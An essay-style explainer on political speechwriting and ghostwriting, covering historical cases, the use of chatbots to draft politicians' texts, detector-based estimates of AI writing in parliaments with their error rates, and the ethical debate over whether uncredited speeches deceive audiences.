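# Speechwriters, Ghostwriting and AI Drafting for Politicians: The Ethics of Delegating Public Argument

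## How politicians' speeches are written

A political speechwriter writes speeches for a politician to deliver and is usually a paid member of the politician's staff. Speechwriting is a form of ghostwriting, in which a text appears under one person's name and its writer gets no credit. Politicians have spoken other people's words since antiquity. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, many of their offices have added AI drafting, in which a large language model, a program trained to produce text, writes all or part of a text that the politician issues as his own. Critics of both practices object that the public hears words the speaker did not think of, and defenders answer that a politician who accepts a text makes it his.

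On 13 May 2026 King Charles III opened a session of the UK Parliament with a speech on energy, policing, housing and more than two dozen planned laws. The published text, the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), attributes nearly every promise and opinion to "My Government" or "My Ministers". The government writes the speech and "the Monarch simply reads it out", according to *What is the King's Speech?*, a guide from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. By custom he reads in a neutral tone so that nobody can infer his own views, as the Institute for Government's *King's Speech* explains. People joke openly about the arrangement. A 1964 cover of the satirical magazine *Private Eye* showed Elizabeth II reading the speech and hoping her listeners realised "I didn't write this crap", the Malay Mail (2023) recalls.

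In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished three roles in speaking. The animator utters the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is "someone who is committed to what the words say". At the State Opening, the King is the animator, officials and advisers whom the public never sees are the authors, and the government is the principal. Goffman pointed out that anyone who reads from a script can voice opinions they do not hold, though he thought it natural to assume that one person fills all three roles, because in most conversation one person seems to.

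The principal takes the blame for a speech. When the House of Commons voted down its reply to the King's Speech in 1924, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, resigned, while George V remained king. In a more ordinary political speech, the politician is both animator and principal, speaking the words and committing himself to them, and only the author is someone else. Even then, people can disagree about who the principal is. Parts of Melania Trump's speech to the 2016 Republican convention matched an earlier speech by Michelle Obama. The anthropologist Susan Blum counted Melania Trump as animator and principal but noted that Donald Trump stood to benefit. The campaign first claimed that Melania Trump had written the speech herself, but a staff writer later took responsibility.

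### From Athens to the White House

Litigants in classical Athens ordinarily had to plead their own cases, and those who could afford it bought their speeches from a logographer, a writer for hire. Critics admired Lysias, the best known logographer, for writing speeches that suited each client's age, rank and temperament, a skill the Greeks called *ethopoeia*, or character-making. According to *Ghosting Authenticity* (Bruss, 2011), the lifelike portrait also hid the hired writer and made the client's case more believable. Modern speechwriters prize the same skill, which they call "voice".

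American presidents have had help with their writing from the beginning. Alexander Hamilton worked on George Washington's Farewell Address, and William Seward suggested phrases for Abraham Lincoln's first inaugural, but both were trusted political allies who helped only occasionally. The first full-time presidential speechwriter was Judson Welliver, a newspaperman who worked for Warren Harding from 1921 under the title "literary clerk" and stayed on under Calvin Coolidge until November 1925. Time's *National Affairs* column credited him with copying Harding's style so well that White House reporters could not tell their writing apart.

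How much Welliver wrote for Coolidge is still in dispute. In *Judson Churchill Welliver, Wordsmith*, Phelps and Pace report that the columnist William Safire, a former Nixon speechwriter, credited Welliver with Coolidge's eloquence, while Coolidge's son insisted that his father laboured over his own sentences. Secrecy makes such disputes hard to settle, and they can continue after the politician leaves office, as the one between the Australian prime minister Paul Keating and his speechwriter Don Watson over the Redfern speech of 1992 did. The professional code is to say nothing about who wrote what. When an audience member asked Ted Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, whether he had written the line that begins "Ask not what your country can do for you", he hesitated and answered "Ask not", according to *The life of a political speech(writer)* (Mapes, 2023).

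Welliver's post grew into a White House speechwriting office. Peter Robinson, just one member of Ronald Reagan's staff, wrote more than 300 speeches during his White House years, according to the Reagan Library. In Britain, permanent civil servants do much of the speechwriting, but they must stay politically neutral and so cannot write party attack lines. Special advisers, the political appointees who serve ministers, write that material instead. The rules that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) published among its evidence allow them to write speeches and to add party political content to what civil servants have prepared.

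### From commission to official record

Mapes, a linguist, interviewed speechwriters, most of them American, took a professional course in Washington, and collected successive drafts from the three writers willing to share them. Non-disclosure agreements and the pace of the job kept Mapes from watching writers work, so the account relies on what they chose to share. It is still unusually detailed about the order of the steps in writing a speech.

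A speech begins with a commission, which can contain little detail. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, Mapes's later book, describes writers who start from a list of the politician's ideas, from a technical brief, or from only their own knowledge of the occasion. The writer then researches the subject and the speaker. A writer whom Mapes calls Evie learned to write for a US governor by going to events, transcribing what the governor said and working out which words came naturally.

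Evie's outline for one long televised speech used bullet points, coloured headings and "XXXX" where a name or figure would go. The governor's communications team sent back two suggestions, both for anecdotes. The first full draft, which may have followed a couple of months later, kept the outline's structure almost unchanged but broke up the sentences for reading aloud, with underlining apparently to mark stress. The text praised bipartisanship, but Evie told Mapes that she did not much care what the other party thought, since its members had written their responses before the governor reached the podium. She aimed to keep the governor's allies happy, a political judgment that was partly her own.

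The draft then goes through clearance, which for a major speech can take longer than the writing. Federal agencies review a State of the Union address to check the wording on their own programmes. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called the address "the hardest speech to write". The UK Government's *Ministerial Code* requires ministers to clear the policy content of major speeches with the prime minister's office at least 24 hours ahead and to keep to collective government policy. The writer often has little say at this stage; Mapes's book cites a speechwriter in a Danish ministry who received revisions marked "not debatable".

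Reagan's speech at the Berlin Wall in June 1987 shows how a speaker can control a text that others write and try to change. When the speechwriters met the president to discuss Robinson's draft, Reagan said only that it was good. Stanford News (2019) reports that Robinson then asked whether there was anything he wanted to tell listeners on the eastern side, and Reagan picked out the passage about tearing down the wall. For three weeks the State Department and the National Security Council fought the passage as crude and provocative. Robinson recalls that they submitted seven alternative drafts, all without the line. An aide took their objections to Reagan, who overruled them. Robinson (2007) wrote in *Letters to the Editor* that a German woman's remark suggested the line, a speechwriter shaped it, and the president insisted on it.

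Robinson has a stake in this account, and he wrote that letter to deny that an American diplomat had composed the passage. But he is not the only source for the main outline. The US National Archives holds a draft of 29 May with the council's comments and edits, which appears in DocsTeach's *Presidential Address* (1987). The historian William Inboden's *The President Who Tore Down That Wall* (2021) also describes officials striking the words from several versions and Reagan restoring them. Reagan did not write the sentence, but he kept it after hearing the case against it, knowing what it committed him to.

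Other speakers shape their speeches by rewriting drafts. Photographs from the Obama White House show typed pages covered in the president's handwriting. Speakers can still change the text as they deliver it, and Bill Clinton alarmed his senior staff by departing from his manuscript to improvise. The official record then attributes the words to the speaker. Even for the King's Speech, whose authorship is no secret, the Speaker of each House reports the text and orders it into the record as the monarch's.

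A politician can exercise his own judgment when he decides what to say, when he edits the draft, and when he delivers the speech, but he doesn't have to at any of these stages. A busy politician can approve a speech assignment he never discussed, skim a draft that three departments have already cleared, and read it out well. Reagan's first response to the Berlin draft was close to that, and he said more only after the writer asked him a further question.

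### Speeches, articles, posts and letters

Speechwriters also write opinion articles, media statements, thank-you notes and replies to constituents. Readers may reasonably make quite different assumptions about who wrote each kind of text.

Set-piece addresses are the easiest case ethically, because listeners to a State of the Union know that the president has a staff, and many know some of their names. Listeners also don't expect a campaign stump speech, the standard five-to-ten-minute talk that a candidate repeats at rallies, to be spontaneous, though writers may adjust it several times a day. Press releases and written statements are mostly issued on behalf of an office, and few readers assume that the minister wrote them personally.

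An opinion article is different because its byline names the politician as the author. British ministers may write for newspapers if they respect collective responsibility, and they may not take payment for articles that draw on their ministerial work. Those rules cover what a minister may commit the government to, but not whether he wrote the article himself. Social media posts are shorter and more informal, and a first-person post from a politician's own account seems more personal than a post from a city's account, even when the same aide runs both.

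A reply to a constituent has one reader, who wrote first and may well hope that the official has read the letter. Political offices value writing these replies less than any other task. Several of Mapes's interviewees began their careers in politicians' letter rooms, where junior staff learn the politician's voice by imitating it. Barton Swaim, who wrote for a governor of South Carolina, compared the experience to listening to twelve-tone music. If the ethics of ghostwriting depends on what the audience believes, these letters are probably more worrying than the great speeches.

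Speeches in a legislature raise a separate difficulty, because they are supposed to contribute to a debate but many are scripted elsewhere. The Ottawa journalist Dale Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (his name for AI), writes that Canadian MPs rely on talking points from their party leaders' offices, and that backbenchers can also read out speeches that civil servants have written about certain bills, a practice he calls "absolutely scandalous". Smith campaigns on this subject and wants the House of Commons to ban prepared speeches and return to a 1956 Speaker's ruling that allowed them only for limited purposes. He nonetheless describes a kind of delegation quite unlike Reagan's. Reagan's staff worked for him and he could overrule them, whereas a backbencher who reads the leader's lines is voicing a text from the people who control his career, and he may have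 had no part in commissioning, drafting or clearing it. For that speech he is perhaps little more than the animator, although voters and readers of the record will treat him as the principal.

Smith was responding to an estimate by *The Economist* that about a fifth of the words spoken in that chamber now come from AI. He found the figure high, partly because much of what MPs read out was already formulaic. But it did not surprise him, since the staff who write MPs' scripts have good reason to pass the job to AI.

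### When a language model drafts

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, then train it further to follow instructions. Given a request, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. What it writes about a politician therefore depends on the request, the training text, and any documents or search results the software supplies.

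The best evidence on how political offices use language models comes from public records requests in Washington state. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) draws on thousands of pages of chat logs, mainly from Bellingham and Everett, which responded most quickly and thoroughly. This sample is too narrow to show how common each use is, and it includes no elected official's own chats. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so no chats were saved.

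The requests staff type into the chatbot are short. Lund's assistant pasted in a state agency's call for grant proposals and asked for a letter supporting the Lummi Nation's application, with some facts about violence in native communities. About half the sentences in the final letter matched the chatbot's output in whole or in part. An aide to Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, typed three sentences and got back a letter urging a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. The letter went out word for word. Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her where it came from, and said she was comfortable with their using the tool. A staff member also asked for a speech for Franklin to give at a transit meeting, but video of the event shows her saying something only vaguely similar.

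Editing ranges from rewriting almost everything to changing nothing. Lund said she reads the draft "top to bottom" and perhaps changes a word or two so that it stays in her voice. An aide can get an outline and a first draft, which took Evie months, in one exchange with ChatGPT, and can skip the research as well. Skipping it is risky. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport when a planner asked for help with a city plan, and it cited a nonexistent state law to an Everett police officer. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these logs, but somebody still has to check what they write.

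One Everett prompt began "What should the Mayor of Everett say" and went on to ask about the value of a new police training centre. Human speechwriters ask the same thing, so the prompt alone does not show that AI replaced the mayor's judgment. Alan Perlman, a corporate speechwriter whom Bruss interviewed, had been at General Motors for a few weeks when he had to write for its chairman. He asked the head of public relations what the chairman should say, and was told to go and write a first draft. In both cases the text existed before the principal had expressed a view, and what mattered was what he or she did with it next.

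ChatGPT complicates Goffman's category of author, which covers choosing both the sentiments and the words. Franklin was the principal of the drone letter because her name was on it. An aide made the request and ChatGPT generated the wording and most of the supporting argument, so no one person was the author in the way Sorensen was for Kennedy.

Speechwriters and language models raise the same three questions. May a politician delegate the writing of a public argument, and if so, how much of it? Who answers for the text when it proves false, or when an opponent demands the reasons behind it? Does the help benefit backbenchers and small-town mayors who could never afford a speechwriter, or politicians who already have a staff of them?

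## How much political speech is now drafted with AI

Politicians rarely disclose that they have used AI drafting, so its prevalence has to be inferred from the text. The usual tool is an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Detectors miss some AI writing and wrongly flag some human writing. The share of human-written texts that a detector flags is its false positive rate, and while AI drafting is still rare, these mistakes can make up much of the flagged total. Parliamentary records are unusually good for measuring this rate because they go back decades. Hardly anyone in politics used a chatbot before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so almost anything a detector flags from before then is a mistake.

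### Speeches in the chamber

*The Economist* published the most widely reported estimate in September 2026. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the magazine took comments, speeches and questions of more than 100 words from Hansard, the official record of debates, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what MPs said in the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, the second-highest rate in a comparison that included the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Smith adds that the rate was the same in Australia as in Canada, about a tenth in the British House of Commons, and higher in the House of Lords.

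These shares cover only contributions of at least 100 words, which excludes heckles, quick replies and short answers. MPs mostly improvise those, so the AI share of all words spoken is probably a little lower. "As much as" suggests that 20% is the top of a range.

Smith worried that a detector might mistake formulaic writing for AI, since MPs' speeches were formulaic long before ChatGPT. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, tested this in the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. He ran Pangram on 300 contributions from before ChatGPT's release and 300 from after it, pairing each later one with an earlier one of about the same length and from the same type of business. Pangram flagged none of the earlier contributions and 43 of the later ones (14.3%) as fully or partly AI-generated. Allen points out that many Senedd members were already reading out what a researcher had printed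 for them before 2022. If stale, scripted prose were enough to trigger Pangram, it should have flagged some of the earlier speeches.

Pangram made no mistakes in 300 attempts, but it may still make some. By a common rule of thumb, a test with no errors in *n* attempts probably has a true error rate below 3/*n*, which here is 1%. Even with a 1% error rate, Pangram would wrongly flag only about three of the 300 later contributions, which leaves about 40 flagged contributions that need another explanation.

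Allen's rate rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's Senedd election. The groups are small (three groups of 100 would give exactly his 43), so the last figure could be eight or nine points too high or too low. He did not choose the samples to represent all Senedd debate, and they cover only English because Pangram cannot process Welsh. The election also enlarged the Senedd from 60 members to 96, so part of the final jump may come from newcomers rather than from returning members changing their habits. Still, an error of nine points would not erase a rise of that size. If Ottawa and Westminster have followed a similar path, the late-2025 figures from *The Economist* are already too low.

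Estimates from companies that sell detectors deserve more caution, because these companies gain from finding a lot of AI text. *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern*, from the detection company Originality.ai, starts with a New Brunswick politician who seemed to read leftover chatbot text aloud, then looks for AI in other political speeches. Pangram is also a commercial product, but Allen and journalists at *The Economist* ran those tests themselves, and Allen's older samples make it possible to check the software's errors without relying on the company's own figures.

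### Written texts in Britain and Sweden

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) has the most open method of these studies. The researchers built their own detector instead of using Pangram, and explained how it reaches each decision. They applied it to 4,209 texts from the UK Parliament, dating from the start of 2021, and 13,565 from the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, dating from autumn 2021. Both sets run to April 2026. They preferred written documents to speeches because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous speech, and it is hard to get a language model to imitate those.

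To train the detector, the researchers picked 1,400 texts from 2014 to 2020 for each country as examples of human writing, then used AI to produce matching versions. Google's Gemini summarised each text and, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary, much as an office might ask a chatbot to expand a few key points. For the UK set, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote half of the AI versions. The researchers then split all the texts into paragraphs.

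The detector itself is a long list of words and word pairs, each with a weight. It scores a passage by adding up the weights of everything on the list that occurs in it:

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here *f* is how often a word or pair occurs, *w* is its weight and *α* is a constant. A score of zero or more means "AI", and a score below zero means "human". Each weight starts at (c₁ − c₀)/(c₁ + c₀), where c₁ is the word's count in the AI examples and c₀ its count in the human ones. A word that occurs 60 times in AI texts and 20 in human texts starts at 40/80, or 0.5, and one that occurs only in human texts starts at −1. The training program then classifies all the example paragraphs, lowers the weights of words that led it to label human paragraphs "AI", raises the weights of words that led it to label AI paragraphs "human", and repeats.

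Suvanto and colleagues show how word choice affects the score of an AI-written sentence about Britain playing "an active and constructive role" in international discussions. It scored about 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which the human writers use more, cut the score to 8.8, and replacing six more words with synonyms cut it to 2.94. Because the score was still on the AI side, they take this as a sign that a few substitutions won't change the detector's result. But their main results count a UK paragraph only if it scores at least 5 in either direction, so the seven changes would have excluded this text. An aide editing a chatbot's draft to sound like the minister could easily make that many.

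They ran the detector in two ways. The whole-text test scored each document as a single unit, so a flag means that AI wrote or heavily edited a large part of it. The paragraph test scored each paragraph of at least 30 words separately, set aside those with scores too close to zero, and flagged the document if any remaining paragraph was classified as AI.

| UK period | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
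|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The 2021 row gives the UK false positive rate, because no minister's office was using a chatbot then. The paragraph test flagged 2.35% of that year's texts. It produces more false positives than the whole-text test because one wrongly flagged paragraph is enough to flag a document, and the average UK document has about twelve paragraphs.

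That makes it possible to correct the 2026 figure. Suppose a share *p* of the texts really contains AI writing, and the detector catches all of it. It will also wrongly flag 2.35% of the remaining texts. The flagged share is then p + (1 − p) × 0.0235, and setting this equal to 0.1545 gives

p = (0.1545 − 0.0235) / (1 − 0.0235) ≈ 0.134

or about 13%. The same sum for Sweden turns 9.4% into 8.5%.

Both assumptions behind the 13% are shaky. The detector surely misses some AI writing, especially after editing, and if it caught only 80%, the true figure would be nearer 17%. The error rate may not be stable either. The paragraph test flagged 3.51% of UK texts in 2022, almost all of them published before ChatGPT's release. The difference from 2021 is small enough to be chance, but ministers' language may also have been drifting away from the 2014–2020 examples. Using 2022 as the baseline gives a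 little over 12%. The published percentages also imply only about 330 UK texts for 2026, fewer than the headline total suggests. The paragraph test flagged 51 of them and the whole-text test seven, so chance alone could move the 15% by about four points either way. It seems safe to say that the true figure is between 10% and 20% and that it rose quickly.

The universities left this correction out of their publicity. Edinburgh Napier University announced that 243 of around 4,200 UK texts contained AI-assisted content. At the 2021 error rate, the detector would flag nearly 100 texts in a collection of that size even if humans had written every word. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* says that a check on texts from 2021 produced only one mistake. That is true of the whole-text test, but the figures of around 10% and 15% come from the paragraph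 test, which made about 18 mistakes on the UK texts from that year.

### Ministers' statements, not MPs' motions

The UK texts are written statements, which ministers use to put announcements on the parliamentary record without making a speech. Suvanto and colleagues call them written statements when they explain their data but "motions" when they report their results. Civil servants normally draft these statements and ministers approve them, so MPs did not write most of the texts. The samples in the paper read like civil service drafting, too. In one from before ChatGPT, the writer is "happy to report" that the UK met all its objectives at an international meeting on whaling.

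The headline about MPs and their motions fits Sweden, where the texts are proposals by members of parliament, but not Britain, where they are written statements by the government. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) is less accurate still, because the researchers deliberately left out speeches, and a Swedish motion is a proposal that the Riksdag may well reject. In early 2026, roughly one in eight of the British government's written statements probably contained at least one paragraph that a language model had written or heavily reworked.

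The British figures are good evidence of how quickly chatbots have spread through government departments, but almost no evidence of what backbenchers do. Ministers were already putting their names to statements that other people wrote, so a civil servant who drafts with AI changes how a statement is written but not whom it is written for. The Swedish figures are closer to what most people probably imagine when they read that politicians are using AI, although staff may have written many of those texts as well.

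In Sweden, the whole-text rate for the latest session is about two-thirds of the paragraph rate, so when a motion contains AI text, that text often seems to make up much of it. In Britain, the whole-text rate is only about a seventh of the paragraph rate, which looks more like AI passages added to otherwise human documents. The texts have similar numbers of paragraphs, so length can't explain much of the difference. But the researchers trained a separate detector for each language and warn against direct comparison, so these differences in working habits are a guess.

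None of the texts disclosed AI use. The researchers searched them all for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Claude", "chatbot" and "language model" and read every match. International guidelines recommend labelling AI use but don't require it.

### Counting telltale phrases

Earlier claims about Westminster rested on a simpler analysis by Pimlico Journal, a British online magazine, which counted words and phrases in Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025. MPs said "I rise to speak" and "I rise today" far more often after ChatGPT's release, DESIblitz reports, and TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons* lists "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating" among the words that rose sharply in use. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat brought up the research in a debate and complained that "this place has become absurd". *The Telegraph* brought the counts to a wider audience, according to Windows Central's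 *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*.

AI probably explains some of the increase, as the timing suggests, but other things changed over the same years. The general election of July 2024 brought in more than 300 new MPs, who have their own habits of speech and pick up one another's. People also absorb phrases from what they read, and by 2025 they were reading a lot of chatbot prose. ChatGPT very likely learned "I rise today" from the US Congress, where it had been a stock opening for generations.

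The choice of phrases can also bias the count. Someone who starts with expressions that already sound like ChatGPT and then looks for a rise will tend to find one, with no false positive rate to compare it against. The Suvanto detector gives "constructive" a strongly AI-leaning weight, yet it scored the whaling statement, which contains the word, at −11.8, firmly human, because of the rest of the text. A phrase count is like that detector with only a few of its weights, so it ignores most of the text.

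*How does congressmember use AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a more careful version of the method to the United States. It rejects AI-text detectors because they produced too many false positives. Instead, it uses earlier research to build a list of words that language models overuse, and measures how far the use of each word departed from its usual level over ten years of congressional speeches. The post acknowledges that this method can show that these words became more common, but not that AI use did. Aggregate counts also can't identify individual AI-written speeches, whereas Pangram and the Suvanto detector classify each text, and someone can then check the result.

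Listening to speeches is not a reliable way to tell which ones were drafted with AI. In June 2025 Elin Jones, then the Senedd's presiding officer, told members that she had started privately guessing which speeches came from AI, and thought she might have heard one in the previous few weeks. In most of the studies that Suvanto and colleagues review, people distinguished AI writing from human writing with 50% to 55% accuracy, about as good as guessing at random.

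### What a detector leaves out

Even a perfect detector would show only that a language model had produced some of the words, not who had asked for them. After *The Economist* published the analysis, some Canadian MPs flatly denied using AI to generate what they say in Parliament, The Canadian Press reports. They may be telling the truth, even about speeches that Pangram flagged, because an MP who reads out someone else's script may not know that AI drafted it.

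A flag on one speech is also weaker evidence of AI use than the rate of flags across a whole chamber. At a false positive rate of 1%, an MP who writes 200 speeches a year unaided would have two flagged on average. Allen quotes an MP in *The Economist* article who denied using AI for his flagged speeches but said he and his assistant joked that his style was full of AI tropes. Allen found this "wildly unconvincing", and he may be right, but nobody can establish that from the text of one speech.

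Detectors also don't show how much work a person did on the draft. Luc Berthold, a Conservative MP from Quebec, told The Canadian Press that he uses AI for research and will probably keep a sentence if it is really good. His colleague Scott Reid used it during question period to find out which rule a heckler was breaking. A detector would probably miss one borrowed sentence and would certainly miss a rule number. The Everett mayor's office sent its drone letter exactly as ChatGPT wrote it, while staff half rewrote the Bellingham letter, yet a detector could easily give both the same label.

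In November 2026 a passenger on a train photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a speech for a party conference in Cardiff. According to AFP's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026), *The Mail on Sunday* said the aide had asked how to make it more "emotive". Downing Street replied that Burnham writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had only sought feedback on a finished draft, and the Press Association reported that none of ChatGPT's suggestions were used in the final version. If so, an AI detector would have found nothing in the speech, although AI had played a part in preparing it. If the aide had accepted a few suggestions, a detector might still have found nothing, or might have flagged a speech that was mostly Burnham's own work.

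AI detectors also can't show whether a speaker meant what they said. On 2 June 2026, according to the debate record on openparliament.ca (2026), a Canadian MP told the House that he had grown tired of Conservative rhetoric, photographed the party's motion, asked an AI what it thought and was now going to read out the answer. A good detector should correctly flag that passage as AI-written, but the MP was openly quoting a chatbot to make a point against his opponents, not passing off its prose as his own. In Goffman's terms, a detector offers a partial clue about the author but cannot identify the principal. It would give the same result for a minister who spent an hour arguing over an AI draft as for one who signed it unread.

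## The objection that ghostwritten speech deceives the public

The usual objection to speaking another person's words is that it deceives the audience, and a version of that complaint is almost two thousand years old. In AD 54 the teenage emperor Nero gave a speech that his tutor Seneca had written for the funeral of his predecessor, Claudius. According to Tacitus's *The Annals* (trans. A. S. Kline, 2017), older men remarked that Nero was the first ruler to need "a borrowed eloquence". Julius Caesar had rivalled the greatest orators, and even Caligula's troubled mind had not harmed his speaking.

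Nobody in this story seems to have been fooled. The old men knew or guessed who had written the speech, and they held it against Nero that he lacked an ability they expected in a ruler. Tacitus adds that Seneca went on supplying Nero with speeches about clemency, perhaps to advertise his own skill. That could only have worked if people knew Seneca had written them.

### Bormann, Haiman and McGrath

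In two articles for the *Quarterly Journal of Speech*, the American speech scholar Ernest Bormann made the modern charge that ghostwriting is dishonest. The first (1960) covered the problems ghostwriting causes critics who study speeches, and the second (1961) covered its ethics. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) quotes the charge that ghostwriting is "a kind of audience deception akin to plagiarism".

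Bormann argued that voters get to know a candidate through what he says and writes, so he has to present himself as he really is. Knapp and Hulbert (2017), in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity*, quote Bormann's example of a speech full of quiet humour, worldliness and sharp intelligence. If the candidate reads it out, Bormann wrote, "then he should be that kind of man". If the humour came from one aide, the worldliness from another and the intelligence from a third, "the speech is a deceit". He also thought his colleagues were inconsistent to condemn ghostwritten student papers but accept ghostwritten speeches. He concluded that apparently nobody should take the speeches of governors and presidents as evidence of "honest, independent ability and achievement".

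Franklyn Haiman, another communication scholar, reopened the argument in 1984 with "Ghostwriting and the Cult of Leadership". The title suggests a harm that goes beyond any single speech. If leaders regularly draw on the combined talents of a staff when they appear in public, people may come to believe that leaders are more gifted than they are, and defer to them more.

David McGrath, an English teacher at the University of South Alabama, drew on his own experience to make Bormann's comparison with student papers. *Uncredited speeches sanction deception*, his 2008 commentary for *The Washington Post* that also ran in *The Spokesman-Review*, describes the job he took in 1972 with a Chicago company called Termpapers Inc. He wrote about 50 papers in six weeks before the authorities closed the business for fraud. The company's president had assured him that the work was legitimate, "Just like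 political speechwriters". McGrath came to agree that the two trades were alike, but concluded that both were wrong. He argues that the writer's consent can't excuse the politician, because term-paper writers consent too. He also argues that politicians differ from actors, whose audiences know that they are watching fiction and can find the writer's name in the programme.

Put together, the argument has four steps:

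1. By delivering a speech as his own, a politician invites listeners to believe that it shows his own mind and ability.
2. When somebody else wrote the speech, that belief is false.
3. The politician knows that it is false.
4. Knowingly causing false beliefs for one's own advantage is wrong.

### Views and abilities

Politicians rarely say outright that they wrote their speeches, but they invite audiences to believe it by speaking in the first person, without naming a writer, from a text the writer has fitted to them. Bruss reports that Alan Perlman counted conveying expertise among the techniques that let him thrive as a speechwriter. In Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey of 20 speechwriters, an American respondent said that only the intended speaker should be able to deliver the speech. So step 1 seems right, at least as a description of what speechwriters try to achieve.

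Step 2 is harder, because listeners may conclude from a speech both that the politician holds the views he expresses and that he has the knowledge, wit and reasoning on display. He can hold the views without having the abilities. Lyndon Johnson's aide Jack Valenti assured him that reporters had heard that he had dictated and revised his landmark address on civil rights himself. The speechwriter Richard Goodwin later said that he had written it, but he also called it "pure Johnson", Knapp and Hulbert report. If Goodwin was right, listeners could correctly conclude that Johnson meant what he said, but any who admired his way with words were admiring Goodwin's.

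Sometimes a politician delivers a speech he neither wrote nor believes. During the 1920 presidential campaign, Warren Harding stopped in the middle of a speech and told the crowd, "I didn't write this speech and I don't believe what I just said".

Voters care about both a candidate's views and his abilities. They want to know what he will do about taxes or a war already under way, and for that his sincere commitment is enough, whoever phrased it. They also want to know how he will handle an unforeseen crisis, which they can't learn from his current positions. To predict that, they have to judge how well he thinks and how much he knows, and a speech that his staff reasoned out for him is misleading evidence. Speechwriters usually answer Bormann by saying that the speaker owns and endorses every word, which is a good answer about his views but not about his abilities.

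A ghostwritten speech still shows some of the speaker's own abilities, including his delivery and, if he chose good writers and edited them well, his judgment. McGrath doubts that voters learned anything about the real Sarah Palin from her speech to the 2008 Republican convention. Matthew Scully had drafted it more than a week earlier for an unknown male nominee, and Palin and a team of John McCain's staff adapted it in the 48 hours before she spoke. But voters did learn that she could hold a large audience, which matters in a politician, though they learned little about her ability to construct an argument.

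McGrath overstates the case when he says that Richard Nixon's speeches revealed his speechwriter William Safire and "little or nothing about Nixon". Nixon liked to write many of his own speeches and often spoke without a text, according to Knapp and Hulbert. Nixon also said that a public figure "shouldn't be just a puppet who echoes his speechwriter".

### Whether everyone knows

The main reply to Bormann is that everyone knows politicians have speechwriters. If so, listeners never form the false belief, and the argument fails at step 2. After McGrath's article appeared, the communications trade publisher Ragan joked in *Are speechwriters duping voters?* that America would next discover that politicians don't direct their own campaign commercials.

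Riley and Brown (1996), in *Crafting a public image*, tested this reply by surveying university business students. Most expected people in important positions to use speechwriters, and their average guess was that 84% do. But they were not entirely comfortable with the practice, and were more sceptical of speakers who don't credit the writer. Most also assumed that the speaker takes an active part in developing the material. Business students probably know more about speechwriters than the general public does, so the public's average guess would likely be lower.

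In a later and larger survey, *What Do Blog Readers Think?*, Gallicano, Cho and Bivins questioned 510 Americans who read a politician's blog at least once a month. They asked whether staff commonly write in the politician's name without saying so, and whether this is acceptable if the politician supplies the ideas and approves the text.

| What staff write in the politician's name | Think it common | Find it acceptable | Object |
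|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on his own blog | 52.1% | 33.9% | 44.5% |
| Replies to readers' comments there | 64.8% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| Comments on other people's blogs | 50.6% | 27.7% | 48.7% |

The researchers concluded that ghostwritten political blogs are not deceptive because most readers expect them. They borrowed a test from the ethics of altered photographs, which treats a picture as honest if reasonable viewers would recognise it as altered. But 52.1% of respondents thought ghostwriting was common, a thin majority in a sample of 510 with a margin of error of about four points. The respondents also came from a paid survey panel with a 14% response rate. About 28% had no view, and nearly 20% did not think the practice common. If only that last group took the byline at face value, about one regular reader in five was wrong about who wrote the post.

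The test also implies, oddly, that any group could make its ghostwriting honest by doing enough of it. Only 34.2% of people who read charities' blogs expected the director to use a ghostwriter, so Gallicano and colleagues judged the same practice unethical for charities. Politicians pass partly because readers already expect less of them.

Still, the surveys weaken Bormann's argument as he put it, because many people in the audience know that politicians have help. About 45% objected to ghostwritten blogs but only about 20% thought the practice uncommon, so at least some of the objectors must have expected it. Those people can't have objected because the byline fooled them. They may have wanted to hear from the politician himself, as blog readers usually hear from the author.

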